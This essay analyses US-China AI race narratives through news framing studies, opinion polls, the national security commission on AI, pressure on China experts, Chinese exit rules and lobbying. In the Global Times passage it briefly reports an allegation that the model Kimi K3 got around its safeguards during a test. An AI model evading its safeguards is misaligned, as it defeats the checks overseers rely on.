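The largest count of race language comes from CSET. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and checked those for four "frames", or standard ways of telling the story: competition, killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush.

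Competition was the most common of the four frames, with 1,702 uses, but it appeared in only about 1.4 per cent of the articles that mentioned AI. More than 95 per cent used none of the frames, and many of these were plain financial reporting. The competition frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015 and later levelled off. The number of articles using it still rose sharply, with 728 uses in 2020 alone, because newspapers were writing much more about AI. A regular reader would therefore have seen more stories about a race.

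Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, produced 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30 per cent. The New York Times produced 105. Much of the apparent news about a race was therefore companies describing themselves. Stone's *International AI Narratives Research* found something similar in 300,000 words of American, British and European talk about AI. Industry speakers used the race metaphor in the same way every time, while academics and campaigners switched between many metaphors.

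The 1.4 per cent figure is a rough measure. Imbrie and colleagues counted an article if a word such as "battle", "rivalry" or "arms race" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. This method includes stories about Google competing with Amazon, and it misses a story that describes a race with China over several paragraphs without putting the words together. Their data also end two years before ChatGPT. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the technology chief of the defence software company Palantir told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" (Povolny 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). Such language has probably become more common since the original count, but nobody seems to have done a new one on the same scale.

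The earlier CSET study *Mainframes* examined more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs to see whether each writer or speaker used the competition frame to explain events, used it to push for a change, or criticised it. Most used it to explain events. The Americans who most often used it to push for a change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

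### Gloomy newspapers

American coverage of AI is also more negative in general, which people sometimes take as a sign of fear. Piper and Pearman used language models to extract the "moral" of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral.

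Most of that difference came from the general negativity of North American newspapers. About 33 per cent of their articles on AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent elsewhere, but their articles on other subjects were even more negative, at 41 per cent. Once Piper and Pearman allowed for how negative each article was, the gap in caution shrank to 5 points. North American newspapers also put less emphasis on "competitiveness" than the others did. This doesn't fit the idea that American journalists are unusually preoccupied with winning, though the measure of caution doesn't separate warnings about the Chinese military from warnings about, for example, biased hiring software.

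Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, used 3,055 texts to compare how the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post covered the rivalry. The Washington Post was more critical of AI, while the South China Morning Post presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. Readers of both papers could learn that AI would make a country powerful. If Washington Post readers also learned that AI was dangerous, they had an extra reason to worry about a rival that was good at it.

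### The racial history of the arms-race story

McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* traces some of the American fear to older stories about Asia. One is the "clash of civilizations", the idea that China and the West are opposed by nature. People who believe this will not expect an agreement on AI to last. Another is the "Yellow Peril", the old European and American fear that people from East Asia would overrun or control the West. McInerney argues that the AI arms-race story reproduces this fear with computers in place of migrants and armies, and coined the term "Yellow Techno-Peril" to describe it.

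The argument is about what the language means, so a count of articles can't settle it. Such stories plausibly make some claims about China easier to believe, for example that its engineers only copy. But race can't explain all of the fear. RAND's engineers rated both Russia and China a serious threat. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of nine countries from early 2026, in which Americans rated their trust in China to behave responsibly in the world at 2.90 out of 7 and their trust in Russia at only 2.51. Russia had invaded Ukraine, so its lower score suggests that conduct matters too.

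A researcher could test how much of the fear about Chinese AI can come from the country's name alone by showing Americans identical reports about an AI programme and varying only the country, for instance China, Russia and a fictional state with the same kind of government. A difference between China and the fictional state wouldn't prove prejudice, since people know real things about China.

### What Chinese state media tell their readers

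Chinese state media usually portray AI itself positively. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Van Noort, who found national pride and optimism throughout state-aligned coverage and almost no discussion of risk. This pattern may predate the current rivalry. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a comparison of 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about AlphaGo, in which the Chinese papers more often portrayed the program as non-threatening. The sample is tiny, but the Chinese coverage contrasts with the anxious articles Chinese officers were writing about AlphaGo in defence journals.

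In 2026 these newspapers presented American obstruction as the threat. In *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, a Global Times investigation from 1 September, Gao and Huang (2026) argue that Washington wants to scare companies away from Chinese open-weight models without formally banning them. They call this a "chilling effect".

Their evidence is mostly real, and much of it comes from American sources. They quote an Axios report that people in government wanted to publicise possible security flaws in Chinese models. They also quote Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who had recommended "soft law that creates FUD", meaning fear, uncertainty and doubt. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude from those words that some influential Americans wanted to frighten customers.

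The article wrongly attributes the views of some Americans to "the US". Ball had left the government, and another person it cites is an academic in San Diego. Gao and Huang also treat security research as part of the campaign, including a cybersecurity firm's allegation that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had got around its safeguards during a test, but they don't show that the allegation is false. American writers make the same mistake when they treat one Chinese professor's article as Beijing's strategy.

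Global Times coverage probably encourages resentment more than fear. It flatters readers by suggesting that Chinese models must be good if Americans are trying to talk customers out of using them. The science ministry's newspaper also flattered its readers when it attributed Anthropic's policies to anxiety. But Gao and Huang wrote in English, for an audience that includes foreigners, so their article is better evidence of how the Chinese state wants others to see the dispute than of what most Chinese people read.

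### The Chinese public on the United States

The Chinese public seems to have become more worried about the United States in 2025. In the Carter Center's polling with Emory University, the share of respondents who agreed that the United States was a threat to China's national security rose from 61 per cent in July and August to 73 per cent between late October and 1 January.

The 12-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since the two waves had 1,428 and 2,506 respondents, but differences in wording might explain it. The summer wave was a pilot, run partly to refine the questions, and small changes to a question can move the answers by several points. In contrast to the rise, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy reported in 2025 that Chinese favourability towards the United States was at a recent high, although still only 2.38 out of 5. Some respondents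 may also have called America a threat because that is a safe answer in China.

AI was not the main reason respondents saw a threat. Of those who did, 83 per cent mentioned Taiwan and 80 per cent mentioned trade, while only 31 per cent mentioned American political values. Trade may include the chip restrictions, but the published results don't separate them. Of all respondents, 68 per cent said the two countries had common interests in technological innovation. The survey came before Mythos, so it can't show whether the public shares the worries about American hacking that spread in Beijing in 2026.

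### The American public on China

American opinion has moved in the opposite direction. Responsible Statecraft's *China hawks are losing the public opinion battle* cites Gallup figures showing that favourable views of China rose 19 points between 2023 and 2026. In a 2026 poll by NPR, the Chicago Council and Ipsos, 37 per cent of Americans called China a rival, 21 per cent an adversary and 18 per cent a partner. The article argues for a less confrontational foreign policy and selects evidence to support that view, but it also reports that 61 per cent still view China unfavourably and that most Americans see it as some kind of threat.

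We can't conclude from this that the Chinese public is now more fearful than the American public, because the polls asked different questions. The Carter Center asked people whether they agreed that the other country was a threat, while the American pollsters offered a choice of labels. Many people who picked "rival" might have agreed with "threat" if offered it. The polls are decent evidence that American views have softened and weaker evidence that Chinese views have hardened.

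Many Americans think China is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of 3,488 adults surveyed in late June said China was more advanced in developing AI, while only 12 per cent said the United States was. Another 18 per cent called them equal, and a third weren't sure. The 36 per cent were wrong if they were thinking of the best models, but they had a better case if they were thinking of robots or of how widely people use AI.

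The impression predates DeepSeek, so DeepSeek can't fully explain it. In GovAI's 2018 survey, 52 per cent of Americans rated Chinese AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46 per cent said this of American research. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that news stories about China catching up might be responsible, but they didn't test this.

In Pew's data, the groups more likely to think China was ahead in AI seem less troubled by it, though this may not hold for individuals. Women were more likely than men to think China was ahead (41 per cent against 31) but less likely to say it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead (36 against 50). Democrats differed from Republicans in the same way.

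Polls on how much Americans care about leading in AI can appear to disagree sharply, mostly because pollsters count different answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall's report on a 2025 Gallup survey, can be compared with Pew's results.

| Survey | Question | Answers counted | Share |
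|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Importance of the US leading in AI | Extremely or very important | 43% |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | The same | At least somewhat important | 77% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Importance of the US having more advanced AI than other countries | Important | 79% |
| RAND, 2025 | Concern if China became the world leader in AI | 6 or more out of 10 | 72% |
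| RAND, 2025 | The same | 10 out of 10 | 38% |

A journalist could honestly report that four in ten Americans care about this, or that nearly eight in ten do.

RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. It concluded that the worry comes from general attitudes to China. If so, better reporting on AI would do little to reduce it, though better coverage of China might help more.

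### Whether framing moves opinion

The most quoted evidence that fear of a rival changes minds comes from the same Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, conducted in April and May 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent when the question included the premise that other nations had developed them first.

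This is a large shift, but Gallup changed the facts it gave people, so the shift isn't a framing effect in the strict sense, which comes from presenting the same facts in different words. Someone can sensibly oppose a weapon that nobody has and want one once an enemy has it. The result shows that support depends on what Americans believe other countries are doing. Coverage that wrongly convinced them a rival had such weapons could therefore increase support, but Gallup didn't test any coverage.

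Gallup didn't name China either. Axios put China in its headline, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, but the article itself refers to foreign rivals and "another country". Citing the headline would therefore attribute to Gallup a finding about China that it didn't make.

In a February 2026 poll by ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, 21 per cent of Americans wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, and another 49 per cent wanted to research them without deploying them. In a second question, 71 per cent agreed with researching and developing such weapons to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use them. Support for research was already 70 per cent before the poll mentioned enemies, so the gap between 21 and 71 per cent does not show that the word "enemies" raised support.

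People who want their country to have lethal autonomous weapons if others do may also want no country to have them. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 75 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats supported working towards a treaty to ban these weapons, after receiving a briefing and arguments from both sides. The two views are consistent if people think the worst outcome is for their country to be the only one without the weapons.

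Distrust of China may also affect support for military AI less than the headlines suggest. Jungherr and colleagues found that Americans who distrusted China were no more likely than those who trusted it to support military AI, and the same was true in the other eight countries. The strongest predictor of support was believing that AI benefits society. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought something so dangerous was too important to leave to others. The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show which belief came first.

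Zhang and Dafoe came closer to a real test of messages. They randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none:

- One said the country should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a national security official.
- Another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

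Everyone then said how much they agreed with investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and with working hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

Only the article with the Musk quotation had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The nationalist article may have had little effect because everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had already read that an arms race was beginning. Its weak effect therefore may not mean that Americans are easier to frighten about a race than about losing one. To measure the effect of describing AI development as a race, Zhang and Dafoe would have needed a comparison group that had not read that description.

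It is also odd that the Hawking article gave the same warning but didn't have the same effect. Readers may have responded to Musk rather than to the argument, or the one clear result may be partly due to chance. Reading a single short article may also change people's answers only briefly, so it can't show whether years of headlines change what they take for granted.

The experiment showed that Americans don't see preparing and cooperating as opposites. Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Gallup found a similar combination in 2025, when 85 per cent agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was under way, and 80 per cent wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, while only 9 per cent preferred speed. Gallup's question didn't mention China, though, and some of the 80 per cent might have answered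 differently if asked about slowing down while China did not.

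## Security agencies and pressure on experts

Officials who write AI policy read intelligence reports and take advice from commissions and think-tank experts, many of whom have worked for the government or hope to. These advisers usually know more about the other country than the public does, but their duties and career interests can lead them to present a threat as more certain than it is.

### Why agencies describe the worst case

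A security agency has to warn of dangers before they arrive. If it misses an attack, people may die and its leaders may lose their jobs, but few people remember a warning that came to nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a threat is 20 times as bad for an agency as raising a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, the agency should warn whenever 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above about 5 per cent. Many of its warnings will be wrong even if its analysts are honest and careful. Politicians mislead the public when they hear that China could do something and repeat that China is about to do it.

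Such warnings are hard to rebut. *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) quotes a foreign policy expert on a campaign to stop American cities buying metro carriages from a Chinese state-owned company, on the grounds that the carriages could carry spying equipment. The expert thought China had many easier ways to spy, but could only call the idea unlikely, not impossible. When a warning comes from an intelligence agency, a sceptic also has to wonder whether the agency has secret evidence.

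Agencies and armed forces also advise on how much to spend against the threats they describe. One of Cerny and Truex's interviewees thought people in Washington exaggerated the danger of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027 because the prospect of war helped persuade Congress to pay for ships and weapons. The same interviewee thought the United States needed those ships, so someone may exaggerate a threat to get money for something they sincerely believe is needed. The interviewees couldn't prove these suspicions about other people's motives.

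### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in 2018. Committee leaders from both parties nominated most of its 15 members, and Trump's commerce and defence secretaries chose the others. Congress told the commission to study AI for the country's "national security and defense needs", but also to look at ethics and international cooperation.

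Several members already had close ties to the security agencies. According to Inside Defense, Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. Work had been deputy defence secretary, and Gilman Louie had run In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies. Four members worked for companies that sell cloud computing. Safra Catz was co-chief executive of Oracle, according to documents obtained by the privacy group EPIC (2020), and the others came from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. None of the 15 members was known mainly as a China specialist, although the commission's conclusions depended partly on what China intended.

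NSCAI's executive director, Yll Bajraktari, had been chief of staff to the president's national security adviser. In his *Letter from the Executive Director*, he thanks government departments for lending the commission civilian and military staff, and says the commission received classified briefings. The commissioners were fairly open about the rest of their work. NSCAI's *Preface* lists about 15 hours of public meetings and more than 2,500 pages of released documents. But readers can't tell how much the findings about China depend on the classified material.

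In their 2021 letter, Schmidt and Work called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. They admitted that much remained to be learned about AI, but cited Henry Kissinger's point that leaders are freest to act when they know least. This is a reasonable argument for acting early against a danger that will be harder to stop later, but it could also justify almost any expensive precaution. Schmidt and Work wanted $40 billion for research and perhaps $35 billion for chipmaking, and foresaw "hundreds of billions in federal spending" in the coming years.

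The commission did not want to cut all ties with China. It said the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research", as Klein reported in the South China Morning Post.

The commission also gave Congress draft legislation, which made its advice easy to adopt. James Langevin and Elise Stefanik, the House members who had led the effort to create the commission, then worked to enact its recommendations. MeriTalk's *Reps Langevin Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations Growing Workforce in FY 2022 NDAA* reports that the 2021 defence act made the Pentagon's Joint AI Center report directly to the secretary of defence. The two members then added nearly a dozen of the commission's proposals to a House committee's draft of the 2022 act, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*. Several of the commission's recommendations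 reached the final law, according to the think tank CNAS (2021). The measures in these accounts mostly concern how the Pentagon organises itself and buys AI, so fear of China helped justify changes that did little to restrict China directly.

Some of the people involved later took other influential posts. President Biden appointed Louie to the President's Intelligence Advisory Board in May 2022 (White House, *President Biden Announces Appointments to the President's Intelligence Advisory Board*, 2022). When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue similar work, with Bajraktari as its chief executive. Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had nominated Schmidt to the commission, joined its board, as did Work. EPIC calls the project a "privatized version" of the commission, funded by Schmidt and his wife.

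While Schmidt led the commission, he and organisations linked to him invested in AI companies more than 50 times, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Newsio (2022). More federal spending on AI could have made those companies more valuable. But Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* also describes his personal and business connections with Chinese AI, which would have given him a reason to play down the threat. His investments are a conflict of interest, but they don't show that his warnings were insincere. Congress wanted people who understood AI, and many of them worked for companies that sold it.

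Congress was probably concerned about China before the commission existed, since Langevin and Stefanik already wanted action on AI. The commission gave them an official account of the threat and a set of remedies. The USCC, a different congressional commission, later went much further in its *Recommendations*, which include a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI.

### Chinese companies and the Chinese military

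American analysts worry about Chinese AI companies partly because the Chinese government can make broad demands of them. China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces, and a 2017 law requires companies and citizens to assist state intelligence work. An American analyst may therefore treat progress at DeepSeek or Alibaba as progress for the Chinese military, even when the company is working on a consumer product such as a shopping assistant.

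Counting civilian AI engineers as a military resource can make the current threat look much larger than it is. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI engineers and 30 of them work on military contracts. An analyst who can't tell which 30 may count all 1,000. The total is a poor estimate of the company's current military work, but it may be a sensible estimate of what the government could demand in a war. A policymaker needs to know which of these the analyst meant.

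In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" of American models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Even if it did, it may not have ordered the copying, since a company might copy a rival's model simply to sell a cheaper chatbot. But any copied ability could reach the military, so American agencies have reason to treat even commercial copying as a security problem.

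Chinese analysts can reason the same way about American companies that work for the Pentagon. But an American company can quarrel with the Pentagon in public, as Anthropic did in early 2026, while a Chinese company would find it much harder to do so with its own defence ministry.

### The case for believing the agencies

The agencies may be right, and some of their claims have support from outside government. Anthropic had accused three of the six companies of distillation in February. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also reports that the company banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. American AI companies benefit when customers and officials distrust their Chinese competitors, but they also see activity on their own systems that outsiders can't.

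Some experts Cerny and Truex interviewed thought the US government still underestimated China. Another, with views closer to the middle, said the government had long underestimated the threat and had since overcorrected by a wide margin. If the first group is right, some of what looks like threat inflation is a late correction.

Secret information deserves some weight, but it doesn't guarantee that an agency is right. American agencies had plenty of it in 2003 and were wrong about Iraq's weapons. An agency is more credible if it says how likely a threat is and if outsiders have been able to confirm its earlier warnings. Its conclusion is also more credible if people with different budgets and interests have reached it too, as they have about distillation.

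### What happened when China experts gave their names

Think-tank experts write much of the public commentary on China. Michael Cerny of Harvard and Rory Truex of Princeton tried to find out whether career concerns affect what these experts say. Between August and October 2023 they emailed 7,841 people connected to 102 think tanks and similar organisations, and 495 (6.3 per cent) took the survey. About a quarter of respondents had expertise in East Asia. Only 6 per cent called themselves Republicans, so Cerny and Truex weighted the answers to adjust.

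The researchers told about half of the respondents that their answers were anonymous. The others had to enter their names, which only the researchers would see. The table gives the weighted answers of the 273 anonymous respondents and leaves out those who were neutral or didn't answer.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The president should declare a new Cold War with China | 3% | 93% |
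| American engagement with China was a failure | 28% | 43% |
| China is a "whole-of-society threat" | 33% | 49% |
| Without rapid action to contain China, the US and its allies will be in jeopardy | 34% | 43% |
| The US military should defend Taiwan against an invasion | 57% | 24% |
| The US should cooperate with China on shared concerns | 78% | 13% |

About 86 per cent of respondents viewed China unfavourably, but they disagreed about policy. Giving their own name had no clear effect on the average respondent's answers.

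About 22 per cent of respondents, or 108 people, said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. The question didn't specify which views, but 60 of the 75 written examples described pressure to sound tougher. If the same proportion applied to all 108, about 17 per cent of the sample knew of pressure to sound tougher. About 34 per cent of the quarter with the least confrontational views reported pressure of some kind, compared with 16 per cent of the most confrontational quarter.

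Among people who reported pressure, those who had given their names were more hawkish. They were more likely to call China an enemy, to want it contained quickly and to support defending Taiwan. The differences were roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale, which is large for a survey.

That finding is only suggestive. It comes from comparing two parts of a group of 108 people, and Cerny and Truex call the analysis exploratory. They also asked about pressure at the end of the survey, so giving a name may have affected who was willing to report it.

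More people left the survey when asked for their names, and those who left tended to view China more favourably. Cerny and Truex argue that these dropouts hid part of the effect of asking for names on people's answers. But the dropouts could also have created part of that effect, since a group that loses its most moderate members will look more hawkish even if nobody changes an answer.

The lack of an average effect is also weak evidence, because giving your name to two academics is much less risky than testifying before Congress. Both researchers are publicly associated with less confrontational views, so respondents who wanted to please them might have softened their answers.

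### Discourse mirroring

Cerny and Truex also interviewed 55 foreign policy professionals between 2023 and 2024. The interviews explain the pressure better than the experiment does. Outright censorship was rare, although one interviewee said a boss had blocked an article for being too critical of current China policy. More often, people noticed which opinions helped their colleagues get ahead. Those who wanted government jobs chose their words most carefully, while people near retirement felt little pressure. One interviewee thought colleagues who were a five on a ten-point scale of hawkishness typically talked as if they were a seven, and called this "hawkflation".

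Few interviewees admitted to misrepresenting their opinions. More commonly, interviewees put their advice in the prevailing language of threat to make it persuasive, which Cerny and Truex call discourse mirroring. One expert began meetings with officials by assuring them that protecting national security came first, then explained why a milder policy would protect it better. Some avoided the word "engagement", especially around Congress. Hawkish interviewees didn't describe any need to soften their language.

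Discourse mirroring can make a group seem more alarmed than it is. Suppose 40 of 100 experts think China is a severe threat and 60 think the danger is moderate. If half of the 60 open with a warning about China to establish their credibility, a congressional aide will hear 70 experts who sound alarmed. Other experts will hear them too, and may conclude that their own milder opinion is unusual and keep it to themselves. Cerny and Truex suspect that this happens but say it is difficult to prove.

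The pressure doesn't always favour hawks. Some respondents in international development felt they had to support cooperation with China, and hawks recalled being outsiders when Washington favoured free trade. So the pressure may be to conform to whatever view prevails at the time. Eric Sayers of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, denies that there is groupthink. He told The Wire China that people in Washington share a concern about China but argue constantly about what to do.

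### Whether AI experts face the same pressure

Cerny and Truex didn't survey AI researchers, and they finished their survey before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese AI a major political topic. Their findings probably apply best to AI policy experts at think tanks, who brief the same officials and compete for the same jobs as the people surveyed. An expert who wants money for safety testing might tell Congress that the testing will help the United States beat China.

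Engineers at AI companies may care more about their employer's opinion than Washington's, and they can often find another job, as Yao Shunyu did when he objected to Anthropic's language about China. University researchers who work with Chinese colleagues may even feel pressure to avoid hostile language. The consultant Paul Triolo told The Wire China that groupthink was spreading from Washington to technology companies through partnerships with Palantir and the military technology company Anduril. That is plausible for companies with Pentagon contracts, but it is one person's impression.

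### Chinese-born scientists in the United States

Scientists born in China have another reason to be careful. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. It also led to charges against university scientists over undisclosed links with China. Prosecutors dropped several of these cases, including one against Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineer at MIT. Scientists who have followed the rules can still fear an investigation, because even a failed prosecution can set their research back by years.

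A Chinese-born researcher who thinks Americans exaggerate the threat may therefore keep quiet, because others could see that opinion as disloyal. Asian American and Chinese American interviewees told Cerny and Truex that they felt pressure to affirm their loyalty to the United States, and that people treated their knowledge of China as compromising. One had received death threats over positions on China policy. Only about ten of the interviewees were Asian American, and they worked on foreign policy, so the interviews don't show how common the fear of seeming disloyal is in AI laboratories.

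Some scrutiny is justified because Chinese spies have reportedly targeted American AI companies. But if investigations silence Chinese-born researchers who have done nothing wrong, American officials lose the advice of people who can read Chinese sources and may know Chinese engineers personally.

### Warnings from the Ministry of State Security

China's main civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, warns the public about AI through its WeChat account. In October 2024 it said that chatbots could leak personal and confidential information (Global Times, *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI*, 2024). In July 2025 it said that malicious users could turn AI into a "hidden weapon" by spreading disinformation or stealing data (Global Times, *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused*, 2025). In August it warned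 about false and biased training data (Zou, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, 2025), and in December it accused foreign forces of using deepfakes against China (Singh, *China Issues Warning Over Foreign AI Deepfakes Targeting National Security*, 2025).

In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned about relay services, which Chinese developers use to reach American models such as Claude and GPT that their makers don't officially offer in China. In a post translated as *AI Transfer Stations*, the ministry said that some of these services have weak security and that users' data had been resold in some cases. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that the ministry was also worried about data leaving the country without permission.

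Most of these warnings concern leaks and false information rather than an American attack. Some are sensible, because an engineer who pastes a secret design into an unknown company's website could expose it. Like any security agency, the ministry also has reason to warn about unlikely dangers, and its June warning conveniently discouraged people from using American models.

Chinese companies can come under suspicion in both countries at once. In September 2026, American agencies accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of copying American models. That same month, China's internet regulator was investigating the two companies on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which cites Gizmodo.

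### Travel advice and exit rules

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) says the authorities feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that Americans would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. The second fear had a precedent, since Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, at American request in 2018.

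GZERO Media (2025) described the instruction to Chinese AI entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the US as advice from local officials rather than an official ban. But Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* reports that officials also told business travellers to disclose their plans before visiting Western countries and to say afterwards whom they had met.

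The restrictions became stricter in 2026. By May, people doing important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). The government had already ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving the country. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission too, even for short trips.

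New national exit rules also took effect on 15 September. The rules let officials stop people from leaving China if they have broken rules on exports or technology trade and the breach could endanger the country's industries or technology. This clause appears in Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026). Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) mentions safety warnings for tourists but omits the clause.

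The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) point out that the clause requires a violation, so officials can't use it against people just because of their job or employer. The travel permissions that Bloomberg describes apply to people who haven't broken any rule, so officials probably require them under some other authority. A researcher who reads only the published regulation would therefore underestimate the restrictions.

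Another clause lets officials bar people from leaving China for six months to three years after they return, if they broke the law abroad in a way that endangered national security or interests. Overseas diplomats can verify what someone did, and provincial governments can impose the ban. The group Human Rights in China, or HRIC (2026), singled out this clause. A researcher might reasonably worry that an unguarded conversation at a foreign conference could count as a violation.

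These rules show that Chinese officials mainly fear losing secrets and skilled people, but not that researchers share those fears. The rules also make it harder for Chinese and American researchers to meet, and so to correct each other's mistakes. Some Western China specialists also became nervous about visiting China after it detained the Canadians Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor in December 2018.

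### How limits on speech distort fear

Censorship can hide fear as well as exaggerate it. For example, a Chinese engineer who thinks American AI is far ahead may not say so because it would sound defeatist.

Chinese colleagues told Truex that his study would probably find the same pressure in China "but on steroids", with experts feeling they had to be tough on the United States. They also thought he couldn't run it there, because people would be too afraid to answer honestly. This is a guess by a few academics, but it means that the lack of Chinese data isn't evidence that experts there face no pressure.

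Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* found that Chinese survey respondents were less emotional about the United States than Chinese media and internet posts suggest. An American analyst who relied on those posts would probably overestimate Chinese hostility. However, Gueorguiev surveyed ordinary citizens, and AI researchers whose travel now needs official approval may have more reason to hide what they think.

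## How fear of China is used in American AI policy debates

Experts who want Washington's attention often open with a warning about China, and so do companies that want something from the government. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 preprint by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Yi-Ling Liu and Coleman Snell, traces how technology firms and investors have used the narrative of an AI race with China to ask for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation.

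### How companies have used the race narrative

Liu described much of this research in Transformer, the news site that Hashim edits. The evidence comes from newspaper advertisements, industry white papers, congressional testimony and lobbying campaigns. It also includes who funded whom and who moved between companies, think tanks and government.

In an early case from 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He made a similar argument in August 2026, calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

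When the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI strategy, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and used competition with China to support every proposal. It cited beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, put more AI into government offices and loosen copyright limits on training data.

The Biden and Trump administrations have both used the narrative of an AI race with China, but to justify opposing policies. Under Biden, officials who thought AGI might be near used it to justify keeping chips from China. Under Trump, officials have used it to justify deregulation and selling American technology abroad. Schmidt's organisations, CSET and RAND were influential under Biden, while Trump's advisers have ties to Scale AI, the investor Peter Thiel and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

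Ó hÉigeartaigh had earlier gone further. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He thinks the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He may be right about Beijing's declared plans, but executives could sincerely believe the story even if it is wrong.

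This kind of research can show that companies use the China argument, but not how well it works. Someone who looks for examples will find plenty but learn little about the campaigns in which nobody mentioned China. Another reason for caution is that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links with Anthropic. Liu discloses this and criticises organisations that the same foundation has funded, which is somewhat reassuring.

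### Telling influence from mere mention

A company that talks about China and then gets its way may have won for another reason. Suppose lobbyists mention China in 80 of 100 campaigns and win 40 of those 80, and also win 10 of the 20 campaigns in which they don't mention it. They win half the time either way, so the 40 wins aren't evidence that mentioning China helped.

Private records in which officials gave China as their reason would be much better evidence than a public speech, as would a legislator changing sides after a briefing on China or a company citing China to support a policy that cost it money. Researchers could also compare similar bills in several states, only some of which faced opposition campaigns that invoked China.

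The timing of a decision can show that a Chinese advance did not influence it. Trump's adviser David Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 to defend Trump's decision to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. The model was a good argument for the decision, but it came out the day Trump revoked the order, so it can hardly have persuaded him.

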